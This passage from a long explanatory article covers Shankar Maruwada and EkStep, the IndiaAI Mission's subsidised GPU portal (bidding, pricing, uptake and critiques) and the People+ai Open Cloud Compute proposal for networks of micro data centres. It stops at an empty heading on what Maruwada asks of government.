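# Shankar Maruwada on the IndiaAI Mission and public AI compute

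## Shankar Maruwada, EkStep and the IndiaAI Mission

Shankar Maruwada is the co-founder and chief executive of the EkStep Foundation, a Bengaluru non-profit that works on public digital systems and artificial intelligence (AI). Before EkStep, he worked in marketing and data analytics and then joined the founding team of Aadhaar, India's national digital identity programme.

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's AI programme. The Cabinet approved it in March 2024 with an outlay of ₹10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees) over five years. Its largest part pays for compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models. Maruwada's published biographies list no post in the Mission, but EkStep works on the same problems from outside government. One of its initiatives has proposed a different way of supplying compute, and the foundation helps public bodies deploy AI services.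 Both efforts draw on India's experience with shared digital systems, Maruwada's field since 2009.

### From marketing to Aadhaar and EkStep

Maruwada started in brand marketing at Procter & Gamble. He and former colleagues from there founded Marketics, one of India's first data-analytics start-ups, and agreed in 2007 to sell it to the outsourcing company WNS. *From Seed to Forest* (Jha, 2023), a history produced with EkStep, describes him as happily retired in his late thirties when he met Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, at a dinner for a TED conference in 2009. About a month later, Nilekani left Infosys to head the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the government body that runs Aadhaar, and Maruwada followed him. Maruwada oversaw marketing and data analytics there. Analytics India Magazine's speaker profile, *Shankar Maruwada* (2025), credits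 him with coining the name Aadhaar.

In 2014 Maruwada managed Nilekani's unsuccessful campaign for Parliament as the Congress party candidate in Bangalore South. That summer Nilekani and his wife Rohini visited edX, the online-course venture of Harvard and MIT, and Rohini asked whether something similar could work for Indian primary schools. The couple set aside $10 million a year for the project, and in February 2015 the group incorporated EkStep, with Maruwada as chief executive. It aimed to improve learning opportunities for 200 million children within five years.

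EkStep's first attempts were learning apps, and they fell far short. About 10,000 children joined one of them, called Genie. The team found that parents accepted digital lessons as a supplement to school but never as a substitute. EkStep therefore dropped the app and began putting QR codes in children's existing textbooks, so that pupils and teachers could scan a chapter's code for extra material. Maruwada calls this "Plus One" thinking, meaning a small addition to something people already use.

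From late 2016 EkStep also developed Sunbird, a set of open-source components for learning platforms. The Ministry of Education used it to create DIKSHA, a national platform for teachers and pupils that opened in September 2017. By Jha's account, more than 35 states and territories have adopted DIKSHA, its codes appear in over 600 million textbooks, and users spent about 60 billion minutes learning on it in the first pandemic year. These figures come from an organisation describing its own work, and they measure how widely the platform was used, which is poor evidence of whether children learned to read.

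EkStep did all this with a staff of 25 to 30. It hired about a dozen small engineering firms to write the code and chose not to use the large Indian software companies that Nilekani's name could have attracted.

Maruwada also advises the state. According to his biography, Early Childhood Matters' *Shankar Maruwada*, he has served on the steering committee for the National Curriculum Framework and on government committees for DIKSHA, NDEAR (the national plan for digital education systems) and iGOT (a training platform for officials). He sits on an expert council on digital public infrastructure at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. Carnegie Endowment's *Shankar Maruwada* includes the usual disclaimer that his published views are his own. Even so, he recommends shared public systems, which his foundation builds and on which he advises the government. This gives him unusual knowledge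 of how such systems work in practice, and also a stake in their adoption.

### Digital public infrastructure

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems on which public bodies and private firms build their own services. Aadhaar is the standard Indian example. UIDAI issues each resident an Aadhaar number and confirms, on request, that a person matches the record for that number. A bank or telephone company can rely on that confirmation when it takes on a customer instead of building its own identity system.

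The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) applies the idea to money. The National Payments Corporation of India, a bank-owned company regulated by the central bank, runs the common system for payment messages. Banks hold the accounts, and competing apps, most of them private, serve customers. Someone using one app can pay someone using another because both apps follow the same rules.

*What is the DPI Approach?* (Massally, Matthan and Chaudhuri, 2023) contrasts this with how governments usually buy technology. A ministry identifies a need, invites bids and receives one large system from one vendor. The system connects badly with others, and the ministry depends on that vendor for every small upgrade. Under the DPI approach, the government takes part in the design. It insists on separate modules and common standards so it can replace one piece without rebuilding the rest. It also prefers protocols,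 which anyone may implement, to platforms, which one owner controls. Data stays with the institutions that hold it rather than moving to a central store.

Private firms supply most of what the public sees. Massally and colleagues consider the firms' participation essential to reaching a whole population, but they want independent standards bodies to write the specifications, because a dominant firm could otherwise shape the rules in its own favor. They also warn that DPI can exclude people or aid surveillance, and they ask for privacy protections to be built into the design.

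The division of labour varies more than the general description suggests. A government authority runs the foundation of Aadhaar, while a company owned by banks runs that of UPI under public regulation. For DIKSHA, a private charity developed the underlying software, and the state officially adopted it and provided a route into schools. Maruwada has worked on Aadhaar and DIKSHA. The government provided authority and reach for both, but it provided the technology only for Aadhaar.

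### EkStep's move into AI

People+ai is EkStep's initiative on using AI for public benefit in India. One of its projects is Open Cloud Compute, a proposed network of data centres that customers could find and use through common standards. David Menezes, a director at EkStep and People+ai, described the wider aim in StratNewsGlobal's *From Aadhaar to AI*. Aadhaar gave India a layer for identity and UPI a layer for payments, and Menezes said his organisation wants an equivalent for AI, with public data platforms on which any institution, start-up or government department could build. He wants to avoid a set of proprietary tools controlled by a few companies. Maruwada's own statements on AI put more emphasis on how organisations learn to use it.

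EkStep's largest current AI effort is on the same subject. EkStep Foundation's *100 AI Diffusion Pathways by 2030* (2026) defines a diffusion pathway as a record of one AI deployment that the next adopter can reuse. Each pathway must include a step-by-step playbook and a toolkit of code, tests, data-governance templates and safeguards. EkStep launched the effort in February 2026 with about a dozen partners, including Anthropic, the Gates Foundation, the UN Development Programme and the governments of Ethiopia, Italy and Kenya.

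The evidence for the idea comes from three farm-advice services. Maharashtra's government and 30 partner organisations took nine months to build the first, MahaVISTAAR. Ethiopia drew on that work and built a comparable service in three months. The Indian dairy cooperative Amul then launched one in three weeks. EkStep attributes the time saved to shared knowledge and says the later adopters were better informed, not necessarily better resourced.

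Some of the saving surely came from there, since the later teams started with working components and a list of known failures. But three successive cases are not enough to separate that effect from others. Amul, for example, already had 3.6 million farmers in its system and records of two billion milk transactions a year. A state government assembling data from many agencies would not have had that advantage. The time to launch also doesn't measure how well the advice serves farmers.

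### The IndiaAI Mission

The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Mission* page dates the Cabinet's approval to 7 March 2024 and gives the aims, which include wider access to computing resources, better data, home-grown AI capability and ethical development. IndiaAI, a division under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, carries the programme out. A government briefing, PIB's *Transforming India with AI* (2025), puts the exact outlay at ₹10,371.92 crore over five years and lists seven parts, which the government calls pillars:

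- Compute: time on GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, at subsidised rates.
- Application Development Initiative: support for AI tools aimed at Indian problems in health care, farming, climate, governance and assistive learning.
- AIKosh: a platform on which developers can find datasets and ready-made models.
- Foundation Models: backing for large, general-purpose models trained on Indian data and languages.
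- FutureSkills: fellowships for 13,500 students and researchers, and training labs in smaller cities.
- Startup Financing: money and help for AI start-ups, including a scheme to take ten of them into the European market.
- Safe and Trusted AI: research on bias, privacy, explainability and auditing, and an AI safety institute.

Compute has the largest allocation, about ₹4,560 crore, or roughly 44 per cent of the outlay. That makes sense because chips are expensive and a start-up or university lab cannot train a large model without them.

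Only some of the seven parts resemble DPI. Compute and AIKosh offer common inputs that many developers can use for their own purposes. The foundation-model pillar instead supports selected companies. IndiaAI received more than 500 proposals and chose four start-ups in the first phase. Start-up support also goes to particular companies. A subsidy alone does not turn a common input into DPI as Massally and colleagues use the term. Cheap GPU time lowers a developer's costs, but moving between providers requires shared standards, which are central to the Open Cloud Compute proposal.

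### What Maruwada has said in public since 2023

Maruwada's datable appearances on AI and digital systems since 2023 are few, and education dominates the early ones.

- June 2023: a podcast, EY's *How technology can improve equitable access to education* (2023), with Amarendra Behera, on DIKSHA and access to schooling.
- December 2023: another podcast, IMF's *AI's Leg Up for the Learning Poor* (2023), with the journalist Rhoda Metcalfe, on how AI can help teachers to close the literacy gap.
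- June 2024: a filmed conversation at the Indian School of Business, ISB's *How Digital Infrastructure Is Reshaping India* (2024).
- 2025: a talk at Cypher, the AI conference of Analytics India Magazine. His speaker profile gives no title for it.
- 20 February 2026: a panel at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi, which he moderated. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Building Population-Scale Digital Public Infrastructure for AI* (2026).

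The two podcasts came out before the Mission existed. As far as can be traced, Maruwada made no recorded statement about it in the three later appearances.

The Indian School of Business (ISB) conversation is the closest in time to the Mission's approval, which came three months earlier. Prakash Bagri, who teaches marketing at the school, conducted the interview, and the June 2024 video is its second part. The starting question was how technology and public infrastructure are related. Maruwada, billed as EkStep's chief executive and a former marketing head at UIDAI, discussed how digital infrastructure was changing Indian industry, governance and society. ISB's summary gives his topic but none of his arguments, and it doesn't mention AI or the Mission, so it isn't evidence of his opinion of public spending on compute.

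He said much more at the Delhi summit, where he opened with economic history. He argued that France was more inventive than Britain in the first industrial revolution, but Britain gained more from it. In the second, Britain led the United States in steel inventions and Germany led it in chemistry, but the United States still came out ahead. He attributed this to diffusion, which he defined as the spread of know-how, trust and institutional capability that lets organisations adopt a technology safely and keep using it. He did not count awareness of AI or access to it as diffusion. He offered no evidence, since a moderator's introduction left no room for it. EkStep's note makes a related argument based on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, according to which the electric dynamo took fifty years to bring broad economic gains because each adopter had to work out afresh how to organise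 around it.

He therefore described what EkStep and its partners want to build as "shared rails that compress learning curves, cost and risk", rather than an app, platform or model. He compared Maharashtra, the first to deploy the farm service, to Edmund Hillary on Everest, and said it would be foolish for the first climber to come down and hide the route.

Later he asked the audience who used UPI, and then who knew how it worked. Hands went down at the second question. He concluded that a technology has to become boring and invisible before a whole population will use it. He also objected to buying AI like ordinary software, which a customer installs and forgets. Using an AI service produces data that improves the model, and the better model attracts more use, so an adopter has to keep investing after the purchase. He closed by saying he hoped people would read DPI as "digital public intelligence"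 by 2030.

These arguments are relevant to the Mission but are not about it. If access does not count as diffusion, cheaper GPU time, which is a form of access, can be at most part of what India needs. Maruwada did not draw that conclusion in Delhi. He was introducing a panel about deployment, and other speakers spoke for most of the hour, so his silence on GPU subsidies is weak evidence of what he thinks of them.

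## Subsidised GPUs under the IndiaAI Mission

Private data-centre companies own and run the GPUs that the government subsidises, and rent them out by the hour through a government website, the IndiaAI Compute Portal. The companies compete on price for the right to supply GPUs, and the Mission pays part of each approved user's bill.

### How the companies bid

MeitY invited bids in August 2024. Its announcement, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), reports that 19 companies applied and ten passed the technical checks, among them Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. Each quoted an hourly price for every type of chip it could supply. The lowest bidder for a chip won approval first, and the others could supply that chip only if they matched the price. Approval lasts three years, with an option for a fourth.

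The bids were far below market prices. For an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train large models, E2E Networks bid ₹149 an hour on a one-month reservation, against a market price of ₹450. But the ministry's discount figures depend heavily on which market price it uses. For on-demand use, it lists ₹480 an hour for one H100 and ₹11,208 for a server with eight, or ₹1,401 a chip. E2E bid ₹170 a chip in both cases, so the ministry shows a 65 per cent discount for the single chip and 88 per cent for the server. The single-chip price is the safer basis for comparison.

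### Applying for GPU time

Researchers qualify if they have an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with five or more citations each), 150 citations in total, or a paper in a sufficiently prominent AI journal. Under IndiaAI's published criteria, start-ups need official recognition, experience in AI, and either ₹50 lakh in annual revenue or ₹1 crore in funding. Students, government bodies and early-stage start-ups have separate categories.

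An applicant logs in with a government digital identity, uploads documents and waits for an official to verify them. The applicant then submits a project proposal with a draft bill. IndiaAI automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for 26 days. A committee reviews anything larger.

The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research group at the Indian Institute of Science, examined the policy for users and found that the automatic route covers only unsubsidised requests, for up to 50 GPUs. Anyone who wants the subsidy has to apply to the committee, however small the job. The committee weighs the clarity of the project, its national importance, its social benefit and the team's experience.

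It also runs on a monthly calendar. Users submit requests between the 1st and the 25th, and the committee publishes its list on the 10th of the following month. A team that applies on 25 March hears 16 days later, but one that is ready on 26 March has to wait for the April window and hears on 10 May, after 45 days. A university can plan around that schedule, but a start-up that wants to try an idea this week will probably pay for a commercial cloud instead.

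### Who gets which subsidy

The maximum subsidy for most users is 40 per cent. MeitY announced this limit in January 2025, and the committee sets the actual percentage for each project.

Companies training foundation models seem to get better terms. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes a person familiar with the scheme as saying that the government covers all of their computing costs. Other work, such as building applications or inference (running a finished model to answer requests), still gets a 40 per cent subsidy. But the published award to Sarvam AI, one of the model builders, is a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore on a bill of ₹246.71 crore, or almost exactly 40 per cent.

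Equity may explain the gap. The government is to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam through instruments linked to its subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The ministry's original call for proposals also allowed for equity investment as well as grants. A model builder might therefore have its full compute costs covered, with 40 per cent as a subsidy and the rest in exchange for shares. This is a guess, because the ministry's announcement sets out no such split.

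The 40 per cent rate also helps to explain the price officials quote most often, ₹65 an hour. In March 2026, IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* listed a server of eight H100s at ₹1,224 an hour before subsidy, or ₹153 a chip. A 40 per cent subsidy reduces that to ₹92, the H100 price the minister gave Parliament alongside the ₹65 average, according to siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*. So ₹65 appears to be an average over strong and weak chips for a user who receives the maximum subsidy. Even with that subsidy, Nvidia's newer B200 would cost about ₹194 an hour.

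### What one job costs

A team using 64 GPUs for 30 days would need 46,080 GPU-hours (64 × 24 × 30), and the cost would depend heavily on which price applies.

| Price basis | Per GPU-hour | 64 GPUs for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Average after subsidy | ₹65 | ₹30 lakh |
| H100, with the full 40 per cent subsidy | ₹92 | ₹42 lakh |
| H100, portal price without subsidy, March 2026 | ₹153 | ₹71 lakh |
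| H100, market price for a one-month reservation, January 2025 | ₹450 | ₹207 lakh |

Most of the saving comes from the bidding, which takes ₹297 off the hourly market price of an H100. The subsidy takes off another ₹61. The market price is nearly two years old, and a large customer could probably have negotiated it down. Even so, the portal is cheap by international standards. The Centre for Society and Policy found global cloud companies charging $3.67 to $4.10 (well over ₹300) an hour for an A100, an older Nvidia chip. The portal's price is ₹136 before any subsidy.

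### From 10,000 GPUs to 38,000

The Mission's first target was 10,000 GPUs. The ten companies in the first round offered 18,693, about 69 per cent of them H100s, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). In March 2025 the government told the upper house of Parliament that 14,517 of these were available at the winning prices, at an average of ₹115 an hour (Rajya Sabha, 2025). More bids raised the total to 34,333 that May (Press Information Bureau, 2025) and to more than 38,000 by February 2026, when the Press Information Bureau (2026) described further expansion as the next phase.

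These totals include chips that companies had promised but not yet installed. In mid-2025, when the official figure was above 34,000, Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reported that about half were in place. Jio and CtrlS, two of the first ten suppliers, had not deployed theirs. Their agreements gave them until 7 August, so they were not in breach.

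Figures for the next expansion have varied. In February 2026 Yotta's head, Sunil Gupta, spoke of another 20,000 GPUs at a session recorded in Digital Watch's *India's AI Future Sovereign Infrastructure and Innovation at Scale*. The figure was 25,000 in a critique published the same month. The bidding round under way in October 2026 was for 10,000. The government has also ordered a large AI computer of its own for a public data centre in Delhi, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

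### Who is using them

The February critique came from the Takshashila Institution, a policy research institute in Bengaluru. *Democratising Compute in India* found that the portal, then almost a year old, had just over 300 users, who were using 15,114 of about 40,000 GPUs, or 38 per cent. The Centre for Society and Policy gives a higher GPU count for November 2025, when IndiaAI had allocated 22,754 GPUs to 194 users. Both figures can be right, because an allocated GPU may belong to a project that has not started.

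By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours, ANI reported, which 38,000 GPUs would supply in about ten days. That total can hardly include the big model builders, since Sarvam's bill alone would buy about 16 million hours at H100 prices. If it covers everyone else, ordinary start-ups, laboratories and government departments have received very little of the pool, and a handful of companies account for nearly all the use.

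Officials blame weak demand, and one told Business Standard in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Suppliers had asked to sell their capacity abroad at commercial rates, and the government agreed so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand picked up.

Takshashila suspects the approval process is the cause. Low prices attract more applicants than the budget can support, so IndiaAI has to vet them, and the time developers lose offsets the money they save. The institute offers this as a possible explanation and has no data on waiting times or rejections. IndiaAI could largely settle the question by publishing those figures.

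Other evidence makes a simple lack of demand hard to believe. Two weeks after the official's remark, the same newspaper, Business Standard, reported in *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) that Indian AI companies with money to spend were struggling to obtain chips, memory and power. Demand on the portal has also grown. The total subsidy allocated by IndiaAI rose from ₹440 crore in November 2025 to about ₹1,326 crore by May 2026, according to the running count in IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, though much of that growth could again be a few large awards.

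The better explanation may be that the scheme offers something many start-ups do not want. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant interviewed in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), estimates that training takes about 80 per cent of the GPU-hours, while more than 60 per cent of the start-ups asking for access want GPUs for inference. A company running a chatbot needs chips every hour of the day, at a price it can build into a customer's contract. Kate complains of uncertain prices and of a seven-day cap on leases, which is a risk even for a team adapting an existing model. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that much of the hardware is better suited to inference than to training frontier models. If both are right, the scheme's rules make it hard to use the chips for the work that much of the hardware suits best.

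In February 2024, before the Mission was approved, Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed to the same problem. It argued that India's AI strategy was mainly about particular uses, for which large general-purpose models had limited value. It recommended fitting compute to smaller models and specific applications, and drawing on private capacity as demand grew. The Mission did turn to private capacity, but it has measured its progress mostly in GPUs. In a second analysis that May, Carnegie Endowment (2024) described compute as a stack of hardware, software and infrastructure, and a GPU count covers only the hardware.

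### The case for 100,000 GPUs

The Mission's chief executive nevertheless expects India to need more than 100,000 GPUs for its next phase of research, according to *India AI Mission CEO highlights plans to scale GPU capacity beyond 100000*. Current use gives this forecast little support. Use could double from the February level and still fit within the existing pool, and it would have to grow more than sixfold to fill 100,000 GPUs.

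Better arguments for building early are that data centres take time to equip and that a country worried about losing access to foreign chips may want spare capacity as insurance. The Carnegie Endowment noted that sovereign AI infrastructure fits India's wider aims on national security and self-reliance. But spare capacity costs money, and until recently private suppliers bore most of that cost because they absorbed the losses on chips that nobody rented.

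The October 2026 round changes this. The government will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and pass it on to users as they apply, an official told Business Standard. Ten thousand GPUs running for five years supply 438 million GPU-hours. At the official's example price of ₹168 an hour for an AMD chip, those hours would cost about ₹7,360 crore, far more than the Mission's total compute budget of roughly ₹4,560 crore. At ₹57 an hour, his example for a weaker Intel chip, they would cost about ₹2,500 crore. The government would recover some of the money from users, but only if they apply for the GPU time.

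It also strengthens an objection that was previously rather weak. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), Nishant Sahdev argues that the government is buying a perishable good, since chips are outdated within a few years and the market makes computing cheaper anyway. The Mission was renting, so the suppliers carried the risk of the chips losing value. A five-year commitment puts much of that risk on the public. Prices on the portal have fallen more slowly than Sahdev's argument implies. The on-demand rate for an H100 fell by only a tenth between January 2025 and March 2026, but five years is still a long time to be tied to one generation of chips.

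Maruwada does not appear to have commented publicly on the subsidy, the number of GPUs or the rules for using them.

Takshashila would replace much of the approval process with vouchers that developers could spend on any cloud service meeting common technical standards. In return, developers would have to release the resulting models and datasets openly. Vouchers would let them start work at once and choose a provider that suits the job. But someone would still have to decide who receives the vouchers, and the openness rule could deter companies whose model is their main asset.

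Cost is the larger difficulty. On the portal, a subsidy of ₹61 brings the price of an H100 down to ₹92 an hour. At the January 2025 market price, reaching ₹92 would take a subsidy of ₹358, almost six times as much. Vouchers would therefore work best if the providers accepting them still had to compete on price and users could easily switch between them. A later Takshashila Institution paper, *The Case for Open Compute Architecture* (2026), calls for publicly funded clusters to use open designs that do not depend on one maker's hardware. Open Cloud Compute, the People+ai proposal, starts from a similar concern about lock-in.

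## Open Cloud Compute, a proposed network of small data centres

Open Cloud Compute (OCC) would let a start-up search the offers of many data centres, large and small, and deal directly with the one it preferred, instead of applying to the government for cheap GPU time as it must under the IndiaAI Mission. People+ai circulated a concept paper for the network in late 2023 and launched the project in May 2024. There is no public record of anyone buying computing time through it.

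### What the project proposes

The main design document is *Mid-Q1CY24 update for [OCC]*, a progress report by Rajagopalan, Bhojwani and Lall (2024). The design has four main elements:

- a discovery interface, where customers can see which computing services are available
- common software interfaces modelled on the Beckn protocol
- certificates and registries that help customers decide which providers to trust
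- recognition of micro data centres as a category of provider, with financial and policy support.

The Beckn protocol is an open set of message formats for buying and selling. The Carnegie Endowment explains that networks built on it let buyers and sellers deal with each other without a platform in between. India's Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC) already uses Beckn for online shopping.

The project aims to stop a few cloud companies from dominating the supply of compute. Mohanty (2024), in *Compute for India*, reported that Indian start-ups found it hard to move their data to another cloud when their needs changed. People+ai's *Open Cloud Compute OCC*, the text of the project's online repository, gives private providers, especially small ones, the leading role and government a supporting one.

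The small providers are micro data centres, which *Micro is the new mega* (Mandi, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2024) defines as facilities that draw 25 to 300 kW and occupy 800 to 3,000 square feet, preferably in smaller cities and running on renewable power. The paper estimates that 300 kW could support nearly 300 H100s. That is about 1 kW per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, so the real number is probably lower.

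### An order from search to payment

Suppose a start-up in Pune wants eight GPUs for three months to run a Marathi speech model, and its customers insist that their recordings stay in India. The OCC document outlines the first two steps of the start-up's order but does not specify most of the rest.

**Search.** The start-up's software sends a request for eight GPUs in India. On a Beckn network, a gateway passes the request to sellers' software, and those with suitable GPUs reply with offers. OCC includes this search step, but its document does not define how a provider must describe a GPU offer. Two offers of "eight H100s" can differ in memory, networking and guaranteed uptime.

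The start-up chooses a provider by comparing prices and checking each provider's certificate, a digitally signed credential that software can verify. The document does not name a certifier or set any tests. International certification can cost a micro data centre $200,000. Mandi and colleagues suggest a simplified Indian certificate costing under ₹5 lakh a year, perhaps from a government testing agency.

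Beckn has standard messages for requesting a quote, agreeing terms and confirming an order. OCC has no published model contract, so the two companies would have to agree between themselves who pays if the service fails.

The start-up now has to load its model and data onto the provider's machines. Rajagopalan and colleagues want this to be "plug and play", but they list compatibility between systems as an open question. One customer they interviewed said that Indian clouds lacked the ready-made tools that Google's cloud offers, and that managing a cluster by hand took three or four engineers.

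Beckn messages can carry payment terms, but the money moves through a bank or payment app. The Open Cloud Compute document does not cover how to measure usage, settle a disputed bill or refund a failed job.

### The launch and the partners

EkStep and People+ai launched Open Cloud Compute on 7 May 2024. According to BloombergQuint's *Nilekani-Backed Open Cloud Compute Could Challenge Big Tech's Data Centre Raj*, Nandan Nilekani held a closed-door session with 24 organisations. Oracle, AMD, Dell and IBM were the four American ones. The Indian ones included Tata Communications and Vigyanlabs, which runs a solar-powered data centre in Mysuru. The Economic Times reported that the partners would take part as providers or customers.

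Their published commitments were modest. According to The Fast Mode, Tecnotree, a telecom software company that joined the project, agreed to build a common interface for different providers' systems, following telecom standards. E2E Networks, one of the IndiaAI portal's suppliers, rents out clusters of 64 or 256 H100s, but it did not reserve any of them for OCC in its partnership announcement, in CRN India's *E2E Networks partners with People+ai to unlock access to compute at scale*.

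Tecnotree's announcement came with an estimate that India needs about 10,000 micro data centres, according to Developing Telecoms' *Multi-company partnership aims to enhance Indian compute capability*. These would draw 250 MW in total at 25 kW each, or 3,000 MW at 300 kW each, which is nearly three times the capacity of all India's data centres at the end of 2023. Mandi and colleagues identified about 119 cities with universities or start-up incubators as possible sites. Building 10,000 centres would mean an average of 84 in each city, so the number is better treated as an ambition than as a forecast.

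Maruwada's colleagues made the public case for OCC. Tanvi Lall, People+ai's director of strategy, argued that only a DPI approach could meet demand across the whole population. Pramod Varma, then EkStep's chief technology officer, said that hundreds of small providers could combine into one very large network, and credited Nilekani with the slogan "micro is the new mega". By February 2026 Varma was arguing a different point in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Dr. Pramod Varma*, that the records India's digital systems produce give the country an advantage in spreading AI.

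Maruwada does not appear to have commented publicly on OCC or shared compute, and he is not an author of either project paper. The "shared rails" he described in Delhi were for passing on experience of deploying AI. He runs the foundation that launched OCC, but that isn't enough to credit him with his colleagues' arguments for it.

### What was running in 2025 and 2026

The project's goal for 2024 was to go live and complete more than one transaction between an Indian provider and a customer. Before the launch, Lall said the network was not yet operational and had no providers, not even Vigyanlabs, according to Global Biz Outlook's *The Top Companies Support The Move To Create An Open Cloud Compute*. In September 2024, Mandi and colleagues still described OCC as a concept. No later report mentions a completed transaction, a capacity figure or a named user.

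The network had no known capacity in 2025 or 2026. Several partners sell computing time, but they do so independently of OCC. The project's repository contains five text files and a request for volunteers to design the architecture, but no software or technical specification. Work may have continued privately, though a network meant to help strangers find one another would have little reason to operate that way.

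The messaging technology was probably not the obstacle. Google Cloud (2025) estimated that setting up a Beckn network took four to five months, even before the release of new software meant to speed it up. Demand looks like the harder problem. Rajagopalan and colleagues surveyed 35 organisations and interviewed seven, which is a small sample. They found that global cloud companies had given young start-ups free credits worth $300,000 to $400,000, which could last up to three years. These start-ups did not want to choose or manage infrastructure.

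Growing companies were more promising. Their bills had become a problem, especially the fees for moving data out of a global cloud. A few founders said they would consider an Indian provider but didn't know which ones were credible. A searchable list of certified providers would help them, even without the rest of the network. These companies are also the customers with the most data and software to move.

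### Whether small data centres are cheaper

Mandi and colleagues found 10 working micro data centres in India and described three in detail. Only Vigyanlabs, at 300 kW, clearly fits their definition, and it offers mostly ordinary processors, with some GPUs. Jarvislabs.ai rents space in other companies' data centres, and PlanckDot builds container-sized units for customers to run.

The note also compares the cost of a "green" centre with that of a traditional one. The green design has 20 racks, 64 GPUs and solar power, and costs ₹60 crore over five years, excluding land. The traditional design costs ₹141 crore. More than half the difference is in hardware and software, because the green design uses open-source programs and simpler equipment. The note acknowledges that a large data centre could make the same savings, so the comparison is weak evidence for building small data centres. The example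 of the green design is Vigyanlabs' centre, and the company's chief executive, Srinivas Varadarajan, co-wrote the note.

The GPUs would not necessarily be cheap either. Sixty-four GPUs running continuously for five years supply 2.8 million GPU-hours. If half the centre's cost is for the GPUs and the rest for its other servers and storage, each GPU-hour costs about ₹107. The A100 is the strongest chip in the mix, and the government portal rents A100s for ₹136 an hour before subsidy. Any idle time would raise the centre's cost per hour.

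### How far the comparison with UPI holds

OCC was billed at its launch as a "UPI moment" for cloud computing. Like UPI, it relies on common rules that competing companies follow. But computing is less interchangeable between providers than payments are, because a job depends on the type of chip, the software written for it, where the data may go and how reliably the machines run. A job can also last for months, whereas a payment takes seconds, so the customer has to trust the provider long after placing the order.

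UPI also started with institutions that people already trusted with their money, under a central bank that could enforce the rules. OCC had a working group of nine volunteers in early 2024, five of them active. OCC would have to use certification to create the trust that UPI got from banking regulation.

The small size of each site also makes it hard to train large models. The GPUs training a large model exchange results constantly, so they usually need very fast connections within one site. Eight micro data centres with 64 GPUs each are therefore not equivalent to a 512-GPU training cluster. Varma's claim that small providers can form one very large network holds for many separate jobs, but not for one big training run. Inference is much easier to spread out because each site can keep its own copy of the model and answer requests separately. A guest on a Carnegie Endowment podcast warned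 that many countries make expensive mistakes by treating training and inference as the same thing.

The project has reasonable answers to some of this. Mandi and colleagues present micro data centres as a complement to large ones, much as rooftop solar panels coexist with solar farms. They point out that useful models can be small. Qure.ai, a medical-imaging company, trained one on about 40 consumer graphics cards in a micro data centre in Mumbai and can run it on a single ordinary processor. Mohanty heard that most Indian start-ups use compute for inference anyway, though the evidence was anecdotal.

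Some of these jobs benefit from having servers close to users. Mandi and colleagues cite research in which 58 per cent of users could reach a nearby small server within 10 milliseconds, while 29 per cent could reach a cloud data centre that quickly. A chatbot user would hardly notice the difference, since the model takes far longer to write its answer. A nearby server is more useful for a fire-detection camera, or for a rural hospital that needs its patient records during an internet outage.

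The best answer to the UPI objection is to sell something more uniform than GPUs. Rajagopalan and colleagues suggest starting with ready-made services, such as chatbots, that run on Indian providers. A given open model works much the same on any provider, so customers could compare providers on price and speed. Ready-made services would also suit the young start-ups that don't want to manage servers, though OCC's providers would then have to compete with the free credits those start-ups already have.

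### The December 2025 white paper

*Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025), a white paper for the government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, recommends a similar approach, with shared standards that give users access to compute and data from many providers. Jain thanks EkStep staff for their input and cites an essay on DPI and AI by Lall and a co-author, but does not cite any OCC document. The paper is explicitly not formal policy.

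Jain's proposal is more cautious than the OCC launch. He would begin with directories, common descriptions of data and resources, access rules and registries. He would add systems for exchanging compute later, as institutions become able to run them, but sets no date. He warns that common standards are hard to achieve among so many different providers, and that a badly designed access system could create new bottlenecks or shut out smaller institutions. He also expects commercial data centres to keep growing alongside any shared system.

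This order makes sense for OCC too. A directory of certified providers would be useful on its own, and it would show whether customers want to buy this way before anyone spends money on a full exchange. It would also reduce the government portal's isolation, since the Takshashila Institution found that the portal has no standard open interfaces to other clouds.

The government seems unlikely to fund the buildings themselves. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said in February 2026 that India would subsidise access to compute rather than data centres, according to Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*. Mandi and colleagues had asked for tax breaks and cheap loans for micro data centres. Two of their other requests fit the government's position better. They want the ministry to add micro data centres to its list of approved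 cloud suppliers, all of which have facilities above 1 MW, and to give micro data centres 15 to 20 per cent of the government's own computing work.

Large companies may build similar networks before OCC is in place. Reliance's plan to invest $110 billion over seven years includes a nationwide network of computing sites close to users, according to ISAS's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. That could bring compute to smaller cities without OCC, but customers would rely on one large supplier unless Reliance also adopted open standards.

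## Datasets, models and applications, and who should build them

Cheap computing time only helps someone who has data to work on and a service to run. The IndiaAI Mission therefore also pays for datasets, foundation models and applications. People in India disagree about which should come first. Nandan Nilekani wants the country to become the world's "use case capital", the place that uses AI most widely. Others, including a former colleague of Maruwada's at EkStep, want India to build its own models.

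### What Maruwada asks of government

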